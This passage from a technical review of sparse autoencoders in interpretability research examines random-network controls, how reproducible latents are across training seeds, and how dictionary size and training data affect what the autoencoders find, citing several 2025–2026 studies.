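- a control with trained weights, in which every occurrence of every token got a new random vector in place of its embedding.

They trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream, with 32 latents active at a time, and sampled 100 latents from each SAE. To test each latent's label, they gave a language model the label and passages with certain tokens marked, and asked it whether the latent fires on those tokens.

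In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the random networks scored lower than the trained ones. This agrees with an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues, whose label scores separated trained from random one-layer networks. The trained and random networks were also much closer to each other in explained variance than either was to the control. Loss recovered can't be used for this comparison, because a random network predicts text so badly that the reconstruction has no performance to preserve.

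The label scores were also insensitive to the quality of the SAE. Heap and colleagues trained much smaller SAEs on the one-billion-parameter model, with only four latents active at a time. These were clearly worse at reconstruction and in splice tests, but their labels scored about as well as those of the larger SAEs.

The control suggests an explanation. It is the only version without a consistent vector for each word, and it scored near chance even though its weights were trained. The label scores therefore seem to depend more on whether activations carry the identity of the word than on whether the network has learned anything. A random network can pass word identity along easily. If an activation is a sparse sum $\sum_i z_i d_i$, multiplying it by any matrix $W$ gives

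$$W a = \sum_i z_i \, (W d_i).$$

The directions change, but the strengths $z_i$ stay the same, so they are just as sparse. At the input, only one token is present at each position, so a dictionary with a latent for every token could rebuild the embeddings perfectly using one latent per position. The SAEs for the largest model had about 262,000 latents, several times the size of the vocabulary.

Random networks may also make activations sparser. In a toy experiment, Heap and colleagues passed data built from sparse features and dense Gaussian noise through a small random network. SAEs could compress the sparse data far better than the noise before either entered the network, but the difference nearly disappeared in the outputs. They don't claim to know which mechanism matters more in the transformers.

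Many latents from the random networks did respond to single words. One from an untrained network fired on "papers" in each of its strongest examples, and one from a randomised network fired on "tasks". To measure this, Heap and colleagues calculated each latent's token entropy,

$$H = -\sum_t q_t \ln q_t,$$

where $q_t$ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its strongest examples. A latent that fires only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of 2.08 nats.

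This measure distinguished the trained networks from the random ones, which the label scores had not done. In the trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the random networks, it tended to be lower and didn't rise in this way. The trained 6.9-billion-parameter model also had some latents with both high entropy and good labels, so they fired on many different words for a reason the label captured. In the random versions, labels generally got worse as entropy increased. Entropy is only a rough measure of abstractness, though, because a latent that fires on unrelated words also has high entropy.

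### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues showed on synthetic data that SAEs can reconstruct activations without finding the true directions. They also ran a different control on real language models, in which they kept the trained network and randomised part of the SAE. In the frozen-decoder version, the decoder vectors are random and fixed, while the encoder trains normally. In the frozen-encoder version, the encoder vectors are random and fixed, and only the thresholds and the decoder train. In the soft-frozen version, the decoder vectors can train, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

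The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Probing scores are the accuracy of a probe that uses only the best latent or best five latents for a concept, and guessing would score 0.5.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
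| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The editing test replaces some latent values for one city with those for another. A good edit of "Paris" using values from "Tokyo" changes the model's answer for the country to Japan but leaves its answer for the language as French. The score averages the edit's success at changing the chosen attribute and at leaving the others unchanged.

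Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that the random baselines match fully trained SAEs is too strong for reconstruction, where the frozen decoder left almost three times as much variance unexplained. Their abstract also uses the best baseline for each score. The probing figure comes from the frozen decoder, which edits badly, and the editing figure from the soft-frozen decoder, which is worse at probing. Across two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three training runs per version, the lack of a significant difference in the other comparisons doesn't show that the scores are equal. But some of the 30 comparisons use especially weak baselines, including one that explained no variance.

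The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any latent being able to reach a given direction is below $10^{-315}$. However, a latent doesn't have to reach a direction exactly to learn something about it. If $r$ is the random starting vector and $v$ is a feature's direction at right angles to it, the vector

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,v$$

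satisfies the constraint and has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The soft-frozen decoder can therefore learn a lot, and its editing score declines as its freedom shrinks, from 0.728 to 0.712 and 0.681 when the required cosine rises to 0.9 and 0.95. With completely fixed decoder vectors from the same random distribution, the score is 0.562.

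The relevant baseline depends on the score. A label test concerns when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. Korznikov and colleagues report an average label accuracy of 0.88 for the soft-frozen decoder and 0.90 for the fully trained SAE, but the soft-frozen version has a fully trained encoder, so this comparison provides little evidence about random latents. The frozen encoder is a better control for labels, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7. That is much worse than the trained SAE, but still surprisingly many usable labels for latents with random encoder vectors. Korznikov and colleagues describe one such latent that fires on words for kindness and other good qualities.

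Probing scores also depend on when latents fire. With one latent, the frozen encoder scored 0.638 and the fully trained SAE scored 0.721. Guessing would score 0.5, so the frozen encoder kept 62% of the trained SAE's advantage over chance. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, since among tens of thousands of random directions some will correlate with almost any concept. The probing test picks the best latent for each concept, so these chance correlations raise the score.

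The editing scores should be compared with 0.5, the average score for an edit that does nothing, since it would never change the chosen attribute but would always preserve the others. At the other layer of Gemma-2-2B and in Llama-3-8B, all the SAEs scored between 0.48 and 0.54, so the test could hardly distinguish good dictionaries from bad ones. At layer 12, the fully trained, soft-frozen and frozen-encoder SAEs all scored clearly above 0.5. The test trains a mask to select which latents to transfer, and a suitable group of latents can produce the right change even if none of them represents a country or a language on its own.

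### What a matching score shows

Suppose that 90% of latents that match one of the network's own units would pass a label test, and that 90% of other latents would pass too. Passing is then no evidence that a latent is one of the network's units, because it is equally likely either way. In terms of odds,

$$\text{odds after passing} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{0.9}{0.9}.$$

The odds don't fall either, so when a random control matches a trained network's score, that score doesn't settle whether the network's latents are meaningful. If only 30% of the other latents passed, the odds would triple. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how far the control scores below the trained network, and reporting only "match" or "no match" loses that information.

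The random transformer control shows what score an SAE can get without anything the network learned. It does not show what score an SAE can get from directions unrelated to the network, because a random network still preserves word identity. Heap and colleagues point out that an SAE may be describing this simple computation correctly. An SAE with random parts instead shows how much of a score depends on learning the directions or the firing patterns. Neither control directly tests whether later layers use the latents as units.

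Korznikov and colleagues cite the random-transformer experiment under an earlier title, *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, as evidence that SAEs find spurious features. Heap and colleagues, who ran the experiment, make a weaker claim. They say that SAEs may well capture more from trained networks than from random ones, but that the average label score is a poor way to detect the difference. Korznikov and colleagues likewise describe their own results as a criticism of evaluation methods rather than a rejection of SAEs.

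Other measures, including token entropy, do distinguish trained from random networks. Heap and colleagues mention a 2024 study in which SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in a trained chess-playing transformer than in a random one. They suggest that language differs from chess because a concept such as "serendipitous" is tied to a rare word, so sparsity in the text already corresponds to meaning. A chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare or correspond to any one input symbol. Agreement between SAEs trained from different seeds also distinguishes trained networks from random ones.

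Structural faithfulness requires evidence from the network's weights or later computation. Heimersheim proposes a test in which a researcher gets five real SAE directions and five invented ones with similar properties, and must tell them apart using the network and at most one prompt, without the dataset. This is possible in toy models of superposition, because training visibly fits the weights to the feature directions. Bushnaq would also start from the computation, by decomposing the weights into simple circuits and reading off the directions each circuit uses. In the animal example, this would reveal both the animals and the attributes.

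## Would a second training run of the autoencoder find the same directions?

If an SAE's directions are the network's own units, a second training run on the same activations should find them again. Researchers test this by changing only the seed, so that the two runs start from different random weights, and comparing the resulting dictionaries. A penalised linear probe reaches the same weights from every starting point, but SAEs have no such guarantee. Published estimates of the share of latents that recur range from under 2% to over 90%, partly because the SAEs differ and partly because studies count recurring latents in different ways.

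### Matching latents between dictionaries

The latents of an SAE have no fixed order. Swapping latents 5 and 900, encoder and decoder vectors together, changes nothing about what the SAE computes, so it would be pointless to compare latent 5 of one run with latent 5 of another. Instead, researchers compute the cosine similarity between every decoder vector in the first dictionary and every decoder vector in the second, and use these numbers to pair up the latents. Suppose that runs A and B have two latents each, with these similarities:

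| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.75 | 0.30 |

Nearest-neighbour matching matches each latent of run A to the most similar latent of run B, so A1 and A2 are both matched to B1. One-to-one matching doesn't let two latents share a match, and it chooses the pairing with the highest total similarity. The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing without trying every pairing. Pairing A1 with B1 and A2 with B2 gives a total of 1.25, while the other pairing gives 0.85, so A2 is matched to B2 with a similarity of only 0.30. If a match requires a similarity of at least 0.7, a common threshold, both latents of run A have a match under nearest-neighbour matching, but only A1 has one under one-to-one matching.

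The choice of rule matters less for real dictionaries. When Gerasimov and colleagues applied both rules to the same SAEs, the two sets of matched latents overlapped by about 98%.

Chance alone doesn't produce matches with a cosine of 0.7. In a space of 768 dimensions, a latent's best match among 16,384 random directions typically has a cosine of only about 0.14. Matched directions can still differ substantially, because a cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, and two unit vectors at that angle have only about half of their squared length in common.

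### From two runs to nine

Paulo and Belrose (2025) drew attention to the problem in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They then matched the latents one-to-one twice, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7. By this definition, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

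Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M. About 35% of the latents in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of appearing in another run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight. Latents must therefore differ greatly in how likely they are to recur. The share of latents unique to one run fell slowly as they added runs, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

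The latents that don't recur, which Paulo and Belrose call orphans, had lower label scores on average, but many were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other run had little similarity to it (cosine 0.10) and fired on short groups of characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose chose this example because the first label scored well and the second badly, so it isn't typical, but it shows that a single run can miss a pattern that a reader would recognise at once.

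Several settings affected the overlap:

- Larger dictionaries agreed less.
- A larger $k$ also reduced agreement.
- Longer training increased it.
- ReLU and gated SAEs trained with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs.

These effects help explain why earlier studies, which used ReLU SAEs with smaller dictionaries, reported that over 90% of latents recurred on GPT-2.

The fraction of latents that recur across runs can depend heavily on $k$. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three TopK SAEs at each of three values of $k$ on Pythia-70M, using a billion tokens. They counted a latent as stable if its decoder vector had a match in both of the other runs. About 64% of latents were stable at $k = 64$ and 56% at $k = 128$, but only 3% at $k = 256$. Most latents at $k = 256$ rarely or never fired, and only about 16%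 of the rest were stable. The activation vectors had 512 dimensions, so a reconstruction from 256 latents is not very sparse.

Low agreement also occurs outside language models. Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, trained SAEs on a small model of hospital records, and only 21% of the latents recurred across three seeds. One latent responded to high troponin, a sign of heart damage, together with a raised white blood cell count. It was the strongest single predictor of death in one dataset. Because so few latents recurred, Sainsbury and colleagues warn against treating individual latents as robust biomarkers.

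Agreement between published SAEs can also be misleading. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. If latents in neighbouring layers of that collection match, the shared seed may be part of the reason.

### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

With two runs, one can only say whether a latent recurred once. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7, each with 16,384 latents, $k = 64$ and a billion tokens in the same order. For each latent in one run, they estimated a reappearance probability,

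$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{X_i}{95},$$

where $X_i$ is the number of other runs that contain a decoder vector with a cosine of at least 0.7 to that of latent $i$. They call a latent unstable if $\hat{p}_i$ is at most 0.05, which means 4 runs or fewer, and stable if it is at least 0.95, which means 91 runs or more. The average was about 0.75, but few latents were near the average. Many recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller, separate group recurred in almost none.

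They repeated the measurement at the same layer for other kinds of SAE with the same dictionary size. HierarchicalTopK is a version of TopK in which one dictionary must work at several values of $k$.

| SAE | L0 | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
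| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The L1 penalty gives very reproducible dictionaries but worse reconstructions. The ReLU SAE explains slightly less variance with 91 active latents than TopK does with 32. JumpReLU is a better compromise because it explains as much variance as TopK (90.2%) with a third as many unstable latents, though it needs 13 more active latents per activation.

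These percentages are approximate. In a separate comparison of networks and layers, Gerasimov and colleagues give 8.0% unstable and 44.7% stable for what appears to be the same TopK setting. The unstable share at this dictionary size ranged from 0.5% at layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B to 21.9% at layer 4 of GPT-2. Widening the dictionary to 65,536 latents reduced the unstable share at layer 4 of GPT-2 from 21.9% to 8.8% but raised it at layer 7 of Pythia-160M from 6.2% to 46.8%, so the drop in agreement that Paulo and Belrose found in larger dictionaries doesn't hold in general.

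The unstable latents were mostly about spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their automatic labels, compared with 11.3% for stable latents. "Phrase" appeared in 4.1% of the unstable latents' labels and 32.0% of the stable ones'. Typical unstable latents fired on words starting with "Tro" or containing "cran", while typical stable ones fired on phrases such as "no longer" or on reflexive pronouns. Given only the labels, GPT-5 sorted 100 latents into stable and unstable with 88% accuracy.

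To see how much the unstable latents matter, Gerasimov and colleagues set some latents to zero and measured the variance explained and, in a splice test, the next-token loss. Unstable latents fire on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%, so the researchers removed four unstable latents, which together fire about 1.6 times as often as one stable latent, for every stable one. Removing the unstable latents still hardly changed the reconstruction or the loss, while removing far fewer stable latents did much more damage. These results are averages over ordinary text, so a latent for "cran" could matter a great deal in the rare passage about cranberries without affecting the average.

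The same method distinguishes a trained network from a random one. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 with random weights, the stable share fell sharply across a wide range of thresholds, although many labels still scored well. However, the difference might simply be due to the size of the dictionary, which had only 16,384 latents for GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens. If the random network mostly passes on the identity of each token, its SAEs have to leave out some tokens or group them together, and each run may do so differently.

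### Why the two studies' shares aren't comparable

The percentages that Paulo and Belrose report aren't directly comparable with those of Gerasimov and colleagues, because the two papers define their categories differently. Paulo and Belrose found that 42% of latents were shared, meaning that they had a match in one other run. Gerasimov and colleagues found that 52% were stable, which required a match in at least 91 of 95 runs. Similarly, the 35% of latents that were orphans in the nine-run experiment had no match in any of the eight other runs, while the 10% that Gerasimov and colleagues classed as unstable could have a match in up to 4 of 95.

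The average reappearance probability of about 75% is the nearest equivalent to the 42%, since it is the share of latents one would expect to find in any one other run. The gap is still large, but the definitions also differ. Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder vectors, and requiring the encoder vectors to match as well can greatly reduce the share of matches. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, applied both criteria to SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits. They found that 48% of latents had a decoder match, but only 1.7% met Paulo and Belrose's stricter definition. The two language-model studies also used different networks, dictionary sizes, training texts and amounts of training, and one examined an MLP while the other examined the residual stream.

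Results can differ greatly even for the same layer of the same network. Lim and colleagues found 64% of latents to be stable in TopK SAEs trained on layer 3 of Pythia-70M with $k = 64$. Jedryszek and Crook also trained TopK SAEs on that layer, but fewer than 10% of the latents in their standard SAEs had a decoder match, and fewer than 2% met the stricter definition. Their dictionaries were twice as large, and the length of training may also have differed. Training length strongly affects stability in this setting. Of the latents Lim and colleagues could classify as stable or unstable, 15% were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after a billion.

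### Why runs end in different places

Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the SAE's loss, which is not convex. If two sets of weights both reach the minimum of a convex loss, so does their average. An SAE's loss can't have this property. If a good dictionary has two latents, swapping them gives a second dictionary with the same loss. But in the average of the two dictionaries, both latents point halfway between the original directions, so the SAE can no longer reconstruct the two patterns separately.

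Swapping latents is harmless because matching undoes it. But a non-convex loss can have many local minima, which are solutions that no small change improves. Different minima can contain different directions. Early differences between runs can also grow, because a latent learns only from activations on which it fires. Paulo and Belrose were surprised that the minima had so little in common. They doubt that the main cause is absorption, in which a specific latent takes over some of the cases that a general one should cover.

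Different minima can also be equally good descriptions of the same structure. Suppose a network stores hue as a position on a circle, with red at 0 degrees, green at 120 and blue at 240. An SAE with one latent for each of these colours can rebuild every hue exactly from at most two of them. Orange, at 30 degrees, is 1.15 times the red direction plus 0.58 times the green one. A second SAE could have latents for yellow, cyan and magenta, at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. It would rebuild orange as 1.15 times yellow plus 0.58 times magenta. If all hues are equally common, the two dictionaries have the same average loss, so which one training finds depends only on the random start. Every latent would have a sensible label, but the highest cosine between the dictionaries would be 0.5, so a comparison with a threshold of 0.7 would find no shared latents.

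Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, suggest that this kind of ambiguity may explain unstable dictionaries. They find that colours, ages, temperatures and days of the week lie along curves or curved surfaces in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. Moving an activation smoothly from the average for one value to the average for the next also changes the model's predictions smoothly, which suggests that the model uses these shapes. Many SAE dictionaries will represent such a shape equally well, whether they use a small group of latents that together span the space around it or tile it with latents that each respond to one stretch.

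In tests on synthetic data with known shapes, Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs were best at assigning a compact group of latents to each shape when about four latents were active at a time. When many more were active, redundant latents fired together on each point. This redundancy may partly explain why agreement between runs falls as $k$ rises, since there are more ways to divide the representation of a shape among latents.

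Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether ambiguity of this kind is enough to make latents unstable. They built activations in 32 dimensions, each the sum of 8 features drawn from a known set of 100. Eighty of the features had unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. TopK SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 features almost perfectly every time. Latents for the 20 features in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25 and didn't line up well with the true directions, though the space they spanned was still more similar between runs than chance would predict.

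Rotation within the plane can't fully explain the 0.25, however. If an SAE spread just four latents evenly around the plane, every direction in the plane would be within 45 degrees of a latent. The cosine of 45 degrees is 0.707, which passes the threshold, so every direction would have a match. The low rate suggests that many of the learned latents pointed partly out of the plane, mixing its features with others, or that the SAE assigned very few latents to the plane.

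The reconstruction error still contained information about the directions these SAEs missed. Gerasimov and colleagues took activations on which exactly one unstable latent fired and subtracted from each the whole reconstruction except that latent's contribution. The remainders clustered around the true directions in the plane. Replacing the unstable decoder vectors with the cluster centres brought them much closer to those directions. The procedure requires knowing how many features to look for, and it didn't improve the reconstruction, so it is a diagnostic rather than a training method.

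For GPT-2, the evidence for ambiguity is weaker. The decoder vectors of unstable latents spread over an effective 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for equal-sized sets of stable latents. The main dimensions in one run also accounted well for the unstable vectors in another. But 450 dimensions is far more than the two of a plane, and any two SAEs that reconstruct the same activations must cover many of the same dimensions. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguity may not explain every unstable latent.

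Lim and colleagues found that latents in crowded regions of the dictionary recurred across runs more often than latents with few close neighbours. They had expected the reverse, because they thought every run would be forced to find an isolated direction. Crowded regions might simply offer more directions to match by accident, so they compared when the matched latents fired. The typical correlation between the activations of a matched pair was 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match, so the recurring latents were detecting the same thing in each run. Lim and colleagues suggest that crowded regions may represent important concepts to which every run devotes many latents, but they didn't test this.

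### Does more training data settle the matter?

Longer training makes the directions more reproducible, up to a point. Gerasimov and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 with between 10 million and 10 billion tokens. The unstable share fell quickly at first, then levelled off at about 8%. The stable share was still rising at the end, but increasingly slowly.

In an October 2026 preprint, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million activations and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They used Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared latent. The table gives results for Gemma-2-2B, including the share of latents whose encoder and decoder vectors were paired with the same latent in the other SAE, regardless of how similar the two latents were.

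| Activations | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, shared | ReLU, same partner | ReLU, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

Good reconstruction needed far less data. With 5 million activations, the BatchTopK SAEs' loss recovered averaged only 0.007 below the reference, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Loss recovered is easy to score well on, but scores for labels and probing were also often close to the reference, and sometimes better. A researcher relying on these scores would find little wrong with the small-data SAE, even though 98% of its latents failed the test for shared latents.

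Having the same partner is weak evidence that the two latents mean the same thing. In one pair with moderate similarity, the latent from the small-data SAE fired on words about cancer and other medical topics, while its partner in the reference SAE fired on mathematical expressions and code.

The experiment varies the amount of data, not the seed, and the SAEs may have started from the same weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list, the latent has the same index in both dictionaries, and one of those two pairs has almost no similarity. That would be very unlikely with thousands of latents and independent starts. If the SAEs did start from the same weights, some of the agreement comes from those weights, and SAEs with different seeds would presumably agree less. A second reference SAE trained on 500 million activations from another seed would have shown how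 much agreement is possible with full data.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of the data and one trained on all of it converge to the same directions as the total amount of data grows. The proof assumes that training finds the best solution and that every best solution contains the same directions. The hue example breaks the second assumption because two different dictionaries are equally good, and adding data cannot make one better than the other.

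### What it costs to make runs agree

One remedy is to train several SAEs and keep the directions they share. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the decoder vectors from many runs, removed near-duplicates, and started a new SAE from the 16,384 vectors that recurred most often. After brief tuning on about 2 million tokens, it explained nearly as much variance as a standard SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. Its average label score rose from 0.818 to 0.850, and the accuracy of probes on a single latent rose from 0.656 to 0.673. Two scores based on ablating groups of latents fell, from 0.269 to 0.258 and from 0.107 to 0.090.

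Pooling requires extra training, although a modest number of runs was enough. It also discards directions that only a few runs found, and some of those may be real but rare features. During tuning, some latents drifted back towards less reproducible directions, which suggests that these directions help with reconstruction.

For someone with only one SAE, Lim and colleagues offer a classifier that predicts which latents would recur in another run. It uses six statistics from a single run, such as how often a latent fires and how similar it is to its ten nearest neighbours. On Pythia-70M, it ranked a stable latent above an unstable one 87% of the time, compared with 61% for firing frequency alone. A classifier fitted on Pythia-70M scored 77% on GPT-2 after the statistics were rescaled to GPT-2's values, but did worse than chance without the rescaling. The method helps to choose which latents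 to trust but doesn't make the dictionary more stable.

Jedryszek and Crook instead added an L2 penalty on the SAE's weights to the training loss. The loss is still non-convex, but the share of latents meeting the strict definition rose from under 2% to about 35% across three seeds on Pythia-70M.

That percentage counts only live latents, and the penalty eliminated about 90% of the dictionary. At $k = 40$, 1,699 of 16,384 latents survived. If 35% of those were shared, that would be about 600 latents, compared with at most about 330 in the original dictionary. The number of reproducible latents therefore grew much less than the percentage suggests. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they didn't train a small SAE without the penalty for comparison.

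They also report that steering succeeded in 13.0% of trials with the penalty and 6.3% without it. This comparison leaves out 115 of the 300 latents sampled from the penalised SAE because they had no valid label. If those count as failures, the rate with the penalty falls to 8.0%.

Another approach gives the latents an order. Gerasimov and colleagues describe a method by Wang and colleagues in which the first few latents must reconstruct the activation as well as they can on their own, then a larger group that includes them must do the same, and so on. This can resolve some ambiguities. If activations in a plane vary more along one axis than along the other, the first latent will point along that axis in every run. Ordering doesn't help in the hue example, where activations vary equally in all directions. HierarchicalTopK, a related method, reduced the unstable share from 9.8% to 2.8% but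 lowered the variance explained from 89.2% to 87.6%. Ordering the latents also assumes that the features are organised that way, which may not be true of the network.

Archetypal SAEs, which Fel and colleagues developed for vision models, tie each decoder vector to typical examples derived from the training data, so the directions have less room to differ between training runs. When Gerasimov and colleagues tried the method on text, they couldn't get competitive reconstructions. The method also ties the directions more closely to the data, which is a drawback for anyone who worries that SAEs describe the data rather than the network.

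### Agreement without faithfulness

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, argue that agreement between runs should be a standard requirement, because the field can't build on earlier findings if each run gives a different dictionary. They propose measuring consistency by the average similarity of matched latents and report 0.80 for TopK SAEs with suitable settings on a language model.

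The average of 0.80 is not the fraction of latents that recur. Every latent could have a match at 0.8, so that all of them pass a threshold of 0.7, or two thirds could have perfect matches and the rest matches at 0.4, so that only two thirds pass. Song and colleagues also report that on synthetic data their measure is a good guide to whether an SAE has recovered the true features.

Synthetic data contain true features of the kind that an SAE is designed to find, but a real network may not. Repeated runs use the same loss and usually the same text, so they can make the same mistakes. The loss favours a merged latent for two properties that always occur together, whatever the seed. In the earlier example of the four animals, a second run could return the same four latents even if the network uses only size. A dictionary that listed the neurons would be the same on every run, whatever the network's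 units were.

Poor agreement between runs doesn't show that a latent is wrong, either. The latent for countries in Supreme Court citations may correspond to something real that the other run missed. If ablating a latent changes the output as its label predicts, that result holds for this network even if another SAE doesn't find the same direction.

Conclusions drawn from the absence of a latent are much less secure. Suppose an auditor searches a dictionary for a latent related to deception and finds none. If about a third of the latents in a typical run are unique to that run, as in Paulo and Belrose's experiment, training with another seed might well have produced one.

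## How do an autoencoder's size, sparsity and training data change what it finds?

Two training runs that differ only in their seed can find different directions by chance, but a researcher's choices of size, sparsity and training data have systematic effects on every run. If a dictionary is too small to include a concept, or its sparsity limit favors mixing two features, training again with another seed won't fix the problem.

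### Splitting, gaps and combinations

In a larger dictionary, several specific latents often replace one general latent, which is called feature splitting. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) recounts an early case that Bricken and colleagues described in 2023. One SAE had a single latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, and a larger SAE had three latents in its place, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text.

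Splitting can be harmless. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports an SAE for Gemma-2-2B with one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". A probe that uses both latents can still detect the letter in either case.

Larger dictionaries also contain latents for things that smaller ones miss, such as individual chemical elements, but even very large dictionaries have gaps. O'Neill and colleagues recount that Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but an SAE with 34 million latents had latents for only about 60% of them.

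Leask and colleagues separated new latents from finer versions of old ones by stitching, or inserting latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If an inserted latent adds a pattern the smaller SAE lacked, the reconstruction improves. If the smaller SAE already captured that pattern, the reconstruction gets worse because the pattern is added twice. For example, if the activation is a unit vector $d$ and both SAEs have a latent that returns $d$, the stitched SAE returns $2d$, and the squared error rises from 0 to 1.

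Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 (43%) had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every latent in the smallest. Adding all 657 to the smallest SAE reduced its squared error by almost 10%. One of them fired on "make sure", and the closest latents in the smallest SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. Random variation explains little of this gap, because 94% of latents had a counterpart in another SAE of the same size.

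The remaining latents in the larger SAE had counterparts in the smaller one, but some resembled several of its latents at once, which is the reverse of splitting. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents, one for each colour and each shape, represents a blue square by activating two of them. If it has room for nine, it can give each combination its own latent and activate only one. The sparsity term in the SAE's loss favours this, although the combinations add no information.

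To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder vectors of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four to rebuild each decoder vector. It rebuilt a latent for Albert Einstein from directions associated with scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Many of the meta-SAE's directions also resembled latents in SAEs of similar size trained directly on the activations. This suggests that latents in a large SAE are partly combinations of latents that a small SAE would contain.

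The decomposition was only partial, since the meta-SAE explained about 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors. Its components described the original latents fairly well. Given the components' labels, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the four wrong options were random latents, so even a rough description would often have been enough.

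### One correct dictionary?

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and its units can't be broken down further. Their results are evidence against the idea that SAEs approach such a set as they grow, since the small dictionaries were incomplete and many latents in the large one could be broken down. They recommend trying several sizes and choosing one to suit the task. Their own probing tests didn't identify a single best size, because the relationship between size and accuracy varied by dataset.

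The network could still have canonical units. As with the elephant direction in the earlier example, a later neuron might respond to the whole Einstein direction, and neither stitching nor a meta-SAE examines that later computation. The experiments also covered only GPT-2 small and, for stitching, Gemma 2 2B.

A dictionary that is too small can also distort the latents it has. In a toy experiment in *Feature Hedging* (2025), a second feature appeared in 20% of cases with the first feature and 10% of cases without it. When the L1 penalty was weak, an SAE with too few latents mixed part of the second feature into its latent for the first. A stronger penalty prevented this, and an SAE with enough latents learned both features correctly.

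### How a general latent develops exceptions

Suppose a network represents "starts with S" along (1, 0) and the word "short" along (0, 1). "Starts with S" is the parent feature and "short" is its child, because "short" never occurs without "starts with S", which also occurs with other words. If we ignore everything else, the possible activations are (1, 0) for another word that starts with S and (1, 1) for "short".

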